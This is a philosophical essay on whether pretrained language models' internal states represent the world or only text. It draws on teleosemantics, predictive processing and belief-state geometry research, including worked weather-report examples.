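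Grouping wordings by the weather they describe can greatly reduce how many numbers a model needs to store. Suppose diaries describe ten kinds of weather, each in 1,000 wordings, and the next word depends only on the kind of weather. A model that stores the probabilities of 100 possible next words for each wording needs 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 numbers. A model that labels each wording with a kind of weather needs 10,000 labels, plus 100 probabilities for each of the ten kinds, or 11,000 numbers in total. If it also learned general rules for recognizing the weather, it would need even fewer numbers and could handle new wordings.

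The example also shows a gap in the argument. The model needs fewer states because it treats wordings alike when the same words tend to follow them. If the same words followed drizzle and mist, using one state for both would be more efficient. Efficiency therefore explains why the model has about ten states rather than 10,000, but those states match ten patterns in which words come next as well as they match ten kinds of weather.

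The terms "proximate" and "ultimate" can also be confusing. An ultimate function is supposed to be something the model achieves by predicting tokens. But in the argument from pretraining, the model predicts tokens by tracking the world, so prediction is the end and tracking is the means. This doesn't refute the argument, because a means can have a function too. If the argument works, though, it shows that some of the model's parts have the function of tracking the world, not that the whole model has the goal of describing it.

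Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to create functions involving the world only in domains where predicting the next token provides the right kind of learning signal. They cite Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of Othello games, whose internal states track the position on the board and affect its predictions. They limit this claim because most text is about subjects without the clear boundaries of a game, which has fixed pieces and exact rules.

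They also suggest that a prompt can give a pretrained model a task involving the world. For example, a prompt might pair colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue light that make up each colour, and end with a new colour word. The correct numbers depend on the colour, not just on the words. Cojocariu replies that learning from a prompt is even more clearly confined to language than the rest of the model's training. The prompt does set a standard by which an answer can be wrong about the colour. But a model could answer correctly by continuing a pattern learned from published colour tables, so success alone does not show that any of its states has the function of tracking colours.

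Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that representing the world could be a means of predicting words. Representing some physics, for example, would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Like Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy, their point counters a bad argument for the text view but does not show that any particular model represents physics.

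Williams accepts this point, though he thinks a pretrained model's task is purely linguistic. A model could start from the true capitals and adjust its answer for a writer who is bad at geography, or it could rely only on how often the names of countries and cities appear near one another. The overall task is the same either way, so Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish the two.

### From the whole system to its parts

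A part often has a different function from the system it belongs to. The heart pumps blood, while its valves stop blood from flowing backwards. Evolution kept the valves because they helped the heart to pump. Similarly, a system that predicts words could contain a part whose function is to track cities, if tracking cities helped the system to predict words.

Butlin's second premise requires only that the information a part carries help the whole system, which does not rule out information about cities. His conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise, that predicting text requires information only about text.

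The valves also help to answer the objection that training scores only the model's final probabilities, not whether a state matches the world. Valves weren't selected separately from the rest of the animal either, but animals with leaky valves tended to die younger, and that was enough to give the valves a function of their own.

But preventing backflow is one of the valve's effects, whereas a model's states don't affect the weather or Australia. A function of tracking something must instead be a function of responding to it. Garson and Papineau give the example of the pineal gland, a part of the brain that has the function of producing the hormone melatonin in response to dimming light. For the rain state to have the function of tracking rain, training must have selected the model for producing that state in response to rain.

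This requires the relevant fact to have varied during training. Australia has the same capital in nearly all the text, so training had little opportunity to select a state for changing when the capital changed. A mechanism that finds the capital of any country is a better candidate, because the correct answer varies by country. So is the rain state, because it rains in some diaries and not in others.

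The later layers must also have used the state, and using it must have lowered the loss because the state matched the world, rather than because it matched the usual wording or the writer's opinion. To tell these explanations apart, we need passages in which the facts, the usual wording and the writer's opinion differ.

Suppose a diarist mentions dark clouds and a rising wind, but expects a fine day and leaves the umbrella at home. The next entry begins "Came back". A state that tracks the weather would raise the probability of "soaked", while a state that tracks the diarist's expectations would not. If the training text contained many passages like this, making the state track the weather would have lowered the loss more than making it track the diarist's expectations. This would be some evidence that the state has the function of tracking the weather, though the words "dark clouds" might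 also make "soaked" more likely without any such state.

Training may also keep a state that tracks the world because the model can use it for many different predictions. A state that registers Canberra as the capital could help predict how "The capital of Australia is" continues, where a new prime minister moves, or where a country opens its embassy. If training kept the state because it helped in all these cases, its function would be more general than predicting how one sentence ends.

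Fiction complicates this argument because the rain state also helps a model predict novels. Training might therefore give the state only the function of tracking the weather in whatever situation the text describes. For a state to have the function of tracking the actual world, training would need to include cases where doing so improved prediction. For example, a real flood affects newspapers, insurance records and the diaries of people who never met, and a model could predict all of them better by storing the fact that the flood happened.

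If a model does have a part with the function of tracking capitals, then in the Warsaw case the model's prediction is still successful, but the part that supplied "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland. A part can fail while the whole succeeds, as when a heart with a leaky valve still pumps enough blood.

Theories based on consumers make the step from whole to part harder. The philosopher Rosa Cao has argued that a single brain cell's activity carries information only about things very close to it, such as the amount of a chemical in the gap between it and the next cell. Garson and Papineau reply that the activity can be about food, because the mechanism that eventually uses it makes the animal eat, and this succeeds only if there is food. Their reply shows that a small part deep inside a system can represent something far away. But it bases what the activity is about on what the final consumer needs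 in order to succeed, and the final consumer in a pretrained model needs only the right word.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe that may help. A fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the barometer can represent the storm even though the storm did not move the needle. In much the same way, rain can lead a diarist to write both the sentence a model has read and the one it has to predict.

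We would say that part of a barometer measures air pressure even if people kept the barometer only to forecast storms. Its makers can check that part against the actual pressure, whereas pretraining never checks a model's state against the actual weather. A closer comparison to pretraining is a maker who has never heard of air pressure and adjusts the instrument only by whether storms follow. The finished barometer contains a sealed metal box that expands when the pressure falls. The maker kept the adjustments that helped predict storms, and they helped because the box responded to pressure. It seems right to say that the box has the function of registering pressure.

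If so, scoring a model only on its predictions does not prevent one of its parts from having the function of registering rain. The comparison is imperfect because pressure acts directly on the box, while rain affects the model only through sentences. Someone who thinks the rain state is about text can therefore say that the wording corresponds to the pressure and the next word to the storm. Someone who thinks it is about rain has to show that the wordings that activate the state have rain in common, not just the words that follow them, and that this explains why the state was useful in training.

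## Do brains that predict their senses show how a text predictor could represent the world?

People can think about rain even though they have access to it only through their senses. According to predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience and philosophy, the brain perceives by predicting its own sensory signals. If that is right, and brains represent the world, then a system can represent things in the world even though it predicts only its own inputs. A language model, which has access to rain only through text, might be another such system.

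### How predictive processing works

A drumming sound indoors could come from rain on the roof or from a neighbour's sprinkler. Sensory signals usually have several possible causes, so the brain has to estimate which cause produced them. Defenders of predictive processing think it does this with a generative model, an internal structure that captures how causes produce signals. Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, writes the basic relation as

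s = g(c) + ω,

where s is the sensory signal, c is its hidden cause, g is the way the cause produces the signal, and ω is unpredictable noise.

Suppose c is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and each millimetre per hour makes ten taps a second on the roof. A brain that estimates 2 mm predicts 20 taps a second. If the ears pick up 50, the prediction error is 30, and raising the estimate to 5 mm would remove it. But the brain based its first estimate on something, such as the time of year, so it weighs the two estimates by their reliability. If they are equally reliable, the best estimate is 3.5 mm. If wind makes the variance of the sound-based estimate four times that of the first, the best estimate is (4 × 2 + 1 × 5)/5 = 2.6 mm.

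In the full theory, the brain has many such models, arranged in layers. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) describes the lowest layer as predicting the signals from the senses, and every other layer as predicting the activity of the layer directly below. When a prediction is wrong, an error signal goes to the layer above, which revises its estimates to account for the error and passes any remaining error up. Lower layers deal with fine detail that changes quickly, and higher layers deal with slower changes, such as those in a friend's temperament after the birth of a first child.

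The brain can also remove an error by acting, which researchers call active inference. In Pain and Mann's example, you wake at night and see a sinister figure in the corner. A figure fits the dim shapes well, and your brain predicts that you will see it better with the light on. This prediction is wrong at first because you are still in bed in the dark, so your brain removes the error by moving your arm to the switch. In the light, a figure no longer fits what you see, and your brain settles on a new estimate, a pile of clothes on a chair.

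Pain and Mann do not treat it as settled that the brain contains such a hierarchy. But the comparison with language models depends only on the weaker claim that such a system could represent objects.

### What makes a higher layer's state about an object?

In a brain that predicts its senses, the lowest layer predicts only sensory signals, and each higher layer predicts only the layer below. If you mistake clothes on a chair for a figure and then notice the mistake, it seems natural to say that one of your brain's states was about a figure and the next was about clothes on a chair. But we need a reason to say that any of these states is about a chair rather than about the activity it helps to predict.

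Many defenders of the theory appeal to resemblance. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski argued in 2016 that a generative model represents the world much as a map does. Distances on a map match distances on the ground, and probabilities in a generative model match the way causes work. Pain and Mann explain his proposal with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. They describe three matches:

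- The rat's state for the lever is linked to its sensory signals in the way that the lever itself produces those signals.
- Its states for the lever and for food affect each other as pressing the lever affects the food.
- Its prior expectation of meeting a working lever matches how common working levers are.

The philosophers Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy defend a similar view, that the whole generative model is the representation and single predictions are only parts of it.

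Resemblance is easy to find, however, because any two complicated things resemble each other in some respect. Facchin's *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* therefore uses Shea's stricter notion of exploitable resemblance. The relations inside the system must affect its later processing, and the things they resemble must matter to the tasks that selection, learning or design gave the system. So an account based on resemblance still has to say what the system's functions are. A generative model might match both the world and the patterns in its sensory input, and we would still have to ask which match matters to its task.

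Wiese applies the philosopher Frances Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content to the problem. When a shop's cash register adds an apple at €1 to a pear at €1, it goes into two states that stand for 1 and then into a state that stands for 2. These numbers are the states' mathematical content. We can also say that the states stand for the price of the apple, the price of the pear and the total due, which is their cognitive content. Egan thinks we assign cognitive content to suit our explanatory interests. Wiese argues that it does not always depend on those interests, and that in predictive processing the mathematics limits what it can be. But Wiese also finds that the theory's general mathematics does not limit cognitive content in any distinctive way, and that tighter limits come from detailed models and the layered structure.

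In the rain example, the brain's estimate is mathematically a number, and the same number could describe a sprinkler. Calling c a "hidden cause" does not by itself connect it to rain, so calling it the rainfall is an interpretation of the equation. The mathematics of a language model has no term for a cause, only tokens, vectors, weights and probabilities, and calling one of those vectors an estimate of the weather is also an interpretation. Both interpretations need further support.

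Pain and Mann use resemblance to explain the content of the model in each layer. They explain the content of signals between layers with Millikan's theory, in which a signal's content depends on what its consumer needs. Each layer consumes predictions from the layer above and errors from the layer below. In the rat, a prediction can then be about the lever, and an error signal is about how far off a prediction was.

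This works only if each layer has a function that involves the world. Pain and Mann argue that a layer's function is at least to reduce prediction error in the long run. Reducing error also makes the layer match the world better, so they treat this function as equivalent to representing the world accurately. But two effects can occur together when only one is a function, as with the heart's pumping and its thumping sound. Pain and Mann also acknowledge that reducing error can make the brain's picture of the world less accurate, as in the illusion that a rubber hand is your own. With text, this happens whenever writers are mistaken, because a model reduces error by predicting what they wrote rather than what is true, as in the Canberra example.

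### The case against distal content

The philosopher Andy Clark contrasts two readings of the theory in a blog post, *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*. On the conservative reading, the brain builds an internal "mirror of nature", and an error signal carries sensory information that the brain has not yet explained. On the radical reading, which Clark prefers, the signal carries information that the brain has not yet used to guide action, and the brain needs only as much internal structure as action requires.

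Clark's example is the gannet, a seabird that dives into the water and folds its wings just before impact. At a steady speed, the time left is roughly the size of an image divided by the rate at which it is growing. If a patch of water fills 10 degrees of the bird's view and is growing by 5 degrees a second, impact is about 2 seconds away. The bird can time its wings without representing its height, its speed or the actual size of the patch.

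Clark still accepts that the brain has internal representations. Replying to a reader, he argues that the theory makes little sense unless a learned model produces the predictions. He expects the representations to contain unfamiliar mixtures of facts about the world, estimates of uncertainty and recipes for action. Daniel Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, similarly argues that the content of the brain's representations is relative to the organism and serves practical success, not accuracy for its own sake.

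Both readings allow some representations, so Dolega argues in *Moderate Predictive Processing* that the dispute is about content. Conservatives have to explain how a state about the environment differs from a state about another part of the brain, which is hard when each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it.

Facchin goes further and argues that these systems contain no representations. On his account, defenders of the theory require a representation to have distal content and get it from an exploitable resemblance. He applies these requirements to a network Simon Bovet designed to control simple robots. The network has a group of artificial neurons for each sense and for the motors, and it learns which changes in one group go with which states in the others.

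In one experiment, a robot imitated a female cricket turning towards a male's song, with a light in place of the song. When the robot turned, the scene swept across its camera, which could trigger a reflex to turn back. Bovet added noise to the motor signals to make the robot swerve. When the learned link between motors and camera was cut, the robot zigzagged and often failed to reach the light. When the link was restored, the network predicted the sweep, which prevented the reflex, and the robot reached the light easily.

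The network therefore predicts its input and acts on its predictions, as the theory requires. But Bovet designed the network's parts to match the states of sensors and motors, and Facchin concludes that only those states matter to its tasks. We can say that the network's activity represents the camera image, but that content is proximal, and the activity's resemblance to the light is not exploitable.

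This argument may not apply to brains, because evolution gave them their functions. Facchin replies that defenders of predictive processing regard perceptual illusions as the best percepts the brain could have produced from its input. If the brain's function were to track the world, he argues, an illusion would be a malfunction. But a system can work as evolution selected it to and still produce a false state. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may often represent a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

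Facchin also denies that Bovet's network gained functions by learning, partly because it learned without feedback, by linking neurons that were active together. Pretraining uses feedback, so that reason does not apply to it. But his point about the network's tasks applies more easily to a language model than to a brain, because the model has no evolutionary past that could give its states other functions.

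### A network that learns from recorded lives

In the analogy with language models, sensory signals are to objects as text is to its subject matter. The brain and the model each receive only the effects of things, and improve by predicting more of those effects. If a brain's states can still be about the things, we cannot conclude that a language model's states are about text just because it receives and predicts only text. But this does not show that the model's states are about the world, since the brain's states may get their content from something other than prediction.

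A thought experiment in the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper helps separate prediction from the other things brains do. It was their reply to a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in two castaways' messages, and begins to answer them without knowing what a coconut is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that millions of people have a brain implant from birth, called a sensorigraph, which records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers cut the recordings into clips of perhaps five seconds and train a network, the S-model, to predict each clip from the ones before it. The trained S-model can continue any recording with convincing sights, sounds, speech and movements, but it has never acted in the world.

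| | Person | S-model | Language model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | sensory signals | recorded sensory signals and movements | text |
| What errors change | current estimates, later learning and action | weights | weights |
| Can act to change its input | yes | no | no |
| Survival depends on the world | yes | no | no |
| Other people's beliefs affect the input | partly, through what they say and do | partly, through what the recorded people say and do | almost everywhere |

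Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the S-model has no more direct access to the world than a language model, because both learn only from data that people produced through their own interactions with the world. The S-model connects the word "rain" to the sound and feel of rain, but linking some of its states to others does not explain how any of them came to be about rain. They say much the same about CLIP, a real model trained to match images with captions. In their view, nothing in that training gives CLIP a function that concerns the things in the pictures.

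Someone who thinks that language models cannot represent rain because they lack senses should therefore accept that the S-model might represent it. Anyone who denies this needs another reason, such as that the S-model cannot act or has no body to keep alive.

### Action

Some of the researchers who developed active inference think that action makes a crucial difference. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo and colleagues contrast the passive models that generative AI learns with the models of living things, which must control the sensory consequences of their actions. An animal constantly tests its best models by intervening in the world, and they argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding. Three of them continued this work in *Shared Worlds, Shared Minds: Toward Physically and Socially Embedded AI* (2025).

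Action provides better evidence about causes than recordings do. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and people open umbrellas on 27 of the rainy days and 7 of the dry ones. A model trained on recordings of those days would learn that it rains on 79% of days with open umbrellas (27 of 34), which is the right figure for predicting more recordings. An agent that opened an umbrella on randomly chosen days would find rain on only about 30% of them, and so could learn that umbrellas don't cause rain.

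However, this concerns how much information a model has about rain, not whether its states are about rain. A model would have to represent rain to wrongly represent umbrellas as a cause of it. The S-model could also correct this mistake if the recordings showed dark clouds before the umbrellas went up, and a language model could correct it by learning from people's explanations.

If a state's content depends on what the system that uses it needs, action bears more directly on that content. Reaching for a light switch succeeds only if a working switch is there, whereas the S-model's prediction only has to match the next clip in the recording.

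But acting helps make a state be about the world only if the results of acting shape that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. They argue that the robot body does nothing to make the language model's states be about apples, because the language model is not trained on the robot's successes and failures.

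### Survival

If a brain's only task were to reduce sensory prediction error, the best place for it might be a dark, silent room, where every signal is easy to predict. Defenders of predictive processing usually reply that animals don't expect to be in such a room, so staying there would produce errors. A hungry animal, for example, expects to eat. Facchin points out that this reply still describes the brain's task in terms of the signals it expects. But animals have these expectations because those that expected food and went looking for it survived, so the full explanation of the expectations includes the food as well as the signals.

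Some active-inference researchers also doubt that reducing prediction error can explain meaning on its own. *The Problem of Meaning* defends the free energy principle, a general account of living things that predictive processing often draws on. But it argues that the principle can't explain how anything has meaning for an organism without enactive cognitive science, which starts from how organisms maintain themselves.

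For a history-based theory, a text predictor's lack of senses matters less than the fact that the need to survive did not shape it. A person and the S-model could receive exactly the same signals of rain. But the person's ancestors stayed alive partly by dealing with real weather, while training kept the S-model's states only because they improved its predictions of recordings. Those states might still have the function of tracking rain, if rain is what links the drumming, the grey sky and the wet coat in the recordings. This function would then come from prediction alone, and the example of brains cannot show that prediction alone is enough, because evolution also shaped them.

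### Text as someone's description

A language model's state may be about what the writer believes, among other candidates. That belief has no counterpart when someone hears rain on a roof, because the sound doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the weather.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the difference between sensory recordings and text as one of degree. Sensory recordings contain far more information about the world's structure, but text contains some. They add that people often learn about things only from others. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium. A language model could be connected to things in the world in the same way, through what people have written about them.

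A critic can reply that people who learn about uranium from others have already handled metal and lifted heavy objects, so they can understand "a heavy metal". *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) makes the related point that people first learn how the world works by interacting with it and then build language on that knowledge, whereas current AI often starts from language and builds other knowledge on it.

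Pain and Mann explain how a brain layer far from the senses can hold more information than the layers nearer to them by comparing it to a housebound analyst who receives letters from many forgetful servants. By combining the letters, the analyst can learn more than any one servant knows. The comparison also fits a language model, which has only text during pretraining. But we naturally imagine an analyst who has seen streets and weather, so the human case doesn't show that testimony alone would be enough for a model to learn about the world. It doesn't show that testimony would fail either, since a chain of testimony can carry information about uranium to someone who has never seen any.

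The difference between sensing and reading is clearest when someone has a false belief. Suppose a woman with a sensorigraph thinks her umbrella is in the hall stand, but her son has taken it. The S-model has to track what she believes to predict that she will walk to the hall. It also has to track where the umbrella is to predict what she will see there, because the recording will show an empty stand whatever she believed.

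In a diary, the empty stand appears only if she mentions it. If she writes "I took my umbrella from the hall" out of habit, nothing in the sentence shows that she is wrong, but another text might, such as a message from her son saying he has the umbrella. The analogy with the senses is therefore closest for text in which facts affect what is written, whatever any one writer believes, as when several people describe the same event or someone copies down a reading from an instrument.

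## When does predicting text well require tracking what lies behind it?

When several people independently describe the same event, estimating what happened helps predict what the next person will write. In a simple case, we can calculate how much this helps and what a model has to store.

### Ten weather reports

Suppose a day is either rainy or dry, with equal chances. Reporters each write one word about it, "wet" or "dry", without talking to each other. Each reporter is right 90% of the time. A model reads ten of these words and has to predict an eleventh.

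There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings of ten reports. Their order makes no difference, because the reporters are equally reliable and work independently. If k of the n reports so far are "wet", Bayes' rule gives the probability of rain, r, as

r = (0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k)) / (0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k) + 0.1^k × 0.9^(n − k)) = 1/(1 + 9^(n − 2k)).

The next report is "wet" with probability 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r). After ten reports k has only 11 possible values, so there are only 11 different predictions. Some of them are:

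| "Wet" reports out of ten | Probability of rain | Probability that the next report is "wet" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 99.98% | 89.99% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 90.0% |

A model that stored a prediction for every string would need 1,024 numbers for ten reports and over a million for twenty, while one that counted the "wet" reports would need only 11 and 21. It could instead keep a running total, the log odds ln(r/(1 − r)), which starts at 0, rises by ln 9 (about 2.2) with each "wet" and falls by the same amount with each "dry". Networks add numbers easily, so a small network gains a lot by storing this total or an equivalent.

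Training to lower the loss favors a model that uses all ten reports. On the eleventh word, a model that uses none of the reports has an average loss of 0.693 nats, one that uses only the tenth has 0.471, and one that uses all ten has 0.326. A predictor given the actual weather would have a loss of 0.325, so the ten reports are almost as useful as the weather itself.

### Pasts with the same future

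The 11 groups of strings illustrate a general result from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what prediction requires. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two pasts in the same group if each possible future has the same probability after both. They proved, under fairly mild statistical assumptions, that this is the simplest grouping that allows the best possible prediction, and that no other grouping as simple does. An ideal predictor therefore needs to track only which group the past belongs to.

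The definition refers to the whole future because two strings can give almost the same prediction for the next word but different predictions later. The prediction for an eleventh report is almost the same whether seven or all ten of the first ten were "wet". If the next four reports are all "dry", the string with seven "wet" reports now has seven of each, and its prediction falls to 50%, while the prediction for the other string stays at about 90%. A model that had treated the two strings alike would get at least one of these predictions wrong.

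This argument applies most directly to a network that reads one word at a time and keeps only its current state. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back at the earlier words whenever it makes a prediction, so it could in principle count the reports again each time. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore hypothesized, rather than proved, that a transformer's layers hold everything about the past that bears on the future, and tested this by experiment in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

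### Belief states

Their experiments use hidden Markov models, which are simple machines for generating text. The machine is always in one of a few hidden states, and at each step it prints a token and moves to a state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can work out a probability for each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state. The term is technical and doesn't imply that a network has beliefs. In the weather example, the belief state is the probability of rain together with the probability of a dry day.

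If η is the belief state written as a row of numbers, the belief state after a new token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the machine, starting in the first, prints x and moves to the second. The 1 stands for a column of ones, so the bottom of the fraction is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula is Bayes' rule again, applied to a hidden fact that can change.

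One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random digit comes next. After "10", the machine is equally likely to be about to print 0 and then 1, or 1 and then a random digit. The observer's belief states after "01" and "10" are therefore different, but they give the same next-token prediction, because 0 and 1 are equally likely after either string. They give different predictions for the digit after that, which is certain to be 0 after "01" but has only a 25% chance of being 0 after "10".

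When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the process is in one of those states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that passages whose points lie close together have similar futures. The arrangement of the points therefore shows which passages an ideal predictor would treat as similar. For the Mess3 process, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

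Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on tokens from Mess3 without showing it the hidden states. They then used linear regression to find the best map from its 64-number vectors to the triangle, and the mapped points formed the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief state went with which passage, the regression sent every passage to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just an artefact of the method.

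In Mess3, different belief states also give different next-token predictions, so the network might have stored only those predictions. A second process rules this out. It outputs two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match, and many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's vectors, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The full pattern appeared only when all the layers were taken together.

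These networks were tiny, and their texts had two or three different tokens. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six ordinary language models with up to nine billion weights. Without changing the language models' weights, they prompted each with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model. They did this for 40 such processes, 30 of them newly invented, chosen partly because the models could learn to predict them from the prompt. Linear probes at the best layer accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief states.

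Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state in a model's activity with a different one, and the model's predictions shifted to match the replacement. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. But next-token probabilities are one component of a belief state, and the researchers acknowledge that changing them alone could have shifted the predictions. The result is stronger evidence that the models hold the information in a belief state than that they use all of it.

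Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, built a close version of the weather example. Each of their passages has three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for signs of it. The signs match the cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the setting. They trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 weights each. In one setting, they never trained the transformers to predict the cause from both signs.

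The networks still predicted it fairly well. Two agreeing signs should give twice the log odds of one, and in the untrained setting the networks' predictions moved the right way but not far enough. Mohammadpour and Franke also found a direction in the networks' activity that corresponded to which way the signs pointed. When they shifted the activity along this direction after one sign, the predictions for the cause and for the other sign changed together, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This suggests that the network uses one estimate for both predictions instead of a separate word association for each.

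Researchers do not yet know whether similar shapes form for the hidden variables of ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for finding such shapes in large models and reports preliminary results.

### Which facts an ideal predictor keeps apart

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) groups world states, whereas computational mechanics groups pasts. A "world state" w is one way things could be, and it determines the probability of each possible next token in each context c. An encoding labels every world state and merges those with the same label. The "task ecology" is the mix of contexts that occur in training.

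Dalla Riva proves that the lowest loss any predictor can reach with a given encoding is the loss that would remain if the predictor knew the world state exactly, plus an excess. The excess is an average of Jensen-Shannon divergences that measures how much the next-token probabilities differ among world states that share a label. It is zero only if states that share a label give the same next-token probabilities in essentially every context that training includes.

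Suppose the weather can be dry, light rain or heavy rain, and reporters write "wet" for both kinds of rain. Merging light and heavy rain doesn't increase the prediction loss, because the text is the same either way. Merging rain with dry weather raises the loss from 0.325 to 0.693 nats per report, an increase of 0.368, if the two are equally likely. The simplest encoding with no excess loss therefore separates rain from dry weather but merges the two kinds of rain. In general, such an encoding preserves every difference that affects the training text and no others.

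Good prediction does not require tracking the weather if the reporters never look outside and all copy the same rain gauge, which is right 90% of the time. A rainy day and a dry day produce identical text if the gauge reads "wet" on both, so the ideal predictor tracks the gauge and does not distinguish between the two days. A probe could still use the predictor's state to guess the weather with 90% accuracy, but only because the gauge is usually right. With independent reporters, the weather itself is the common cause of their reports, and tracking a nearer cause would not be enough.

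The theorem describes the best possible predictor, and Dalla Riva stresses that it doesn't show that training will produce one. Gradient descent may stop at a worse solution, and a network may be too small to keep every useful distinction. A network may also keep a distinction without fully using it in its predictions. The theorem also assumes a label for each world state, whereas a language model has to infer the state from text and may remain uncertain about it.

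### Two descriptions of one number

After six "wet" reports out of ten, an ideal predictor's state corresponds to a 98.8% probability of rain. It also corresponds to the class of passages that continue the way passages with two more "wet" than "dry" reports do. Anyone who knows the probability can work out the class, and vice versa.

Researchers define belief states in both ways. Balcells and colleagues define a belief state as the probabilities of the hidden states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any quantity computed from past tokens that is sufficient for predicting future ones, without referring to hidden states. The two definitions group pasts in the same way unless the hidden-state model contains redundancy, as *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out. A model with separate states for light and heavy rain would be redundant if the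 difference between them never affected the text.

The two descriptions still differ in what counts as an error. On about one dry day in 7,000, six of the ten reporters will write "wet" by chance. A state about the weather is then wrong, because it indicates rain on a dry day, but a state about the class of passages is correct, because the passage belongs to that class and "wet" follows such passages 89% of the time.

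The 98.8% probability of rain was reasonable on that day only if the reporters usually used "wet" and "dry" correctly. If they instead wrote "dry" on 90% of rainy days and "wet" on 90% of dry ones, every string of reports would be exactly as common as before, because rain and dry weather are equally likely. The same training would then produce the same network with the same loss, but the chance of rain after six "wet" reports would be 1.2%. The text and the network are the same in both cases, so a state that is well calibrated about rain in one is badly wrong in the other.

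Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text. Likewise, Mohammadpour and Franke could not recover the exact causal role of the hidden fact from their data, because the same frequencies would occur if one of the signs caused the hidden fact, which then caused the other sign. In their experiment the hidden cause also had its own token, so the network's estimate of the cause was also a prediction about text.

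Shalizi and Crutchfield call their groups of pasts "causal states", but the name doesn't show that the states are about the world. They mean "causal" only in the very weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that these states are guaranteed to show what would happen under different circumstances only if we observe the whole system. Text records only a small part of the world, so states built from it show only what predicts what.

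Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from efficiency gives no reason to prefer either description. The probability of rain and the class of passages are the same number, so storing either takes the same amount of memory.

### Can new settings break the tie?

Training text contains more than weather reports. If it also covers floods, umbrellas and cancelled cricket matches, the wrong-way-round world becomes harder to fit to the text, because its rivers would have to flood after sunshine. Each new subject rules out some of the hidden processes that could have generated the text.

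Dalla Riva proves a related result, that adding new kinds of context can split groups of world states but never merge states that were separate. Suppose one context in a hundred asks about the river, and the next word is "flooded" 90% of the time after heavy rain but 10% of the time after light rain. Merging the two kinds of rain now raises the average loss on rainy days by about 0.0037 nats per prediction, so an ideal predictor distinguishes them.

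A small experiment by Dalla Riva shows the same effect in real training. The networks learned from Lisp code, in which every opening bracket needs a closing one, without labels marking the code as balanced or unbalanced. A network trained on code with the brackets removed predicted properly bracketed code no better than code with its brackets scrambled. When a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, the loss was 0.46 lower on properly bracketed code than on scrambled code, and the gap rose to 0.78 when all of it kept them.

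New settings can also rule out a crude version of the text view. For example, a tourist board might print "dry" every day. If six of ten honest reporters have written "wet" and the tourist board's report comes next, an ideal predictor gives "dry" a probability of 100%. But it has to retain the 98.8% to predict the honest report that follows, so its state can't just be about the next word.

But the model's state could still be about the class of passages with the same whole future. That class gets finer whenever the facts that an ideal predictor tracks get finer. For example, when river reports separate heavy from light rain, they also separate passages that lead to "flooded" from those that don't. Belonging to this class is a single property of passages, like coming before talk of puddles, and not a list.

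Tests on settings left out of training don't distinguish between the two descriptions either. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks succeeded in the untrained setting, which suggests that they used a shared method of combining evidence rather than a memorized table of strings. Someone who favours the text view can accept that and describe the shared method as a rule about how words affect the chances of later words.

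### Is the simpler description the right one?

The weather explains the reports far more briefly than any catalogue of passages does. A mechanism that generates the reports needs only two kinds of day and one figure for reliability, but a mechanism that predicts them needs a different state for every possible difference between the number of "wet" and "dry" reports, and this difference can grow without limit. Shai and colleagues note that generating data typically takes a much smaller mechanism than predicting it. If we should interpret a state by the simplest account of the patterns it exploits, the brevity of the weather explanation seems to favour interpreting the state as being about a hidden fact with two values.

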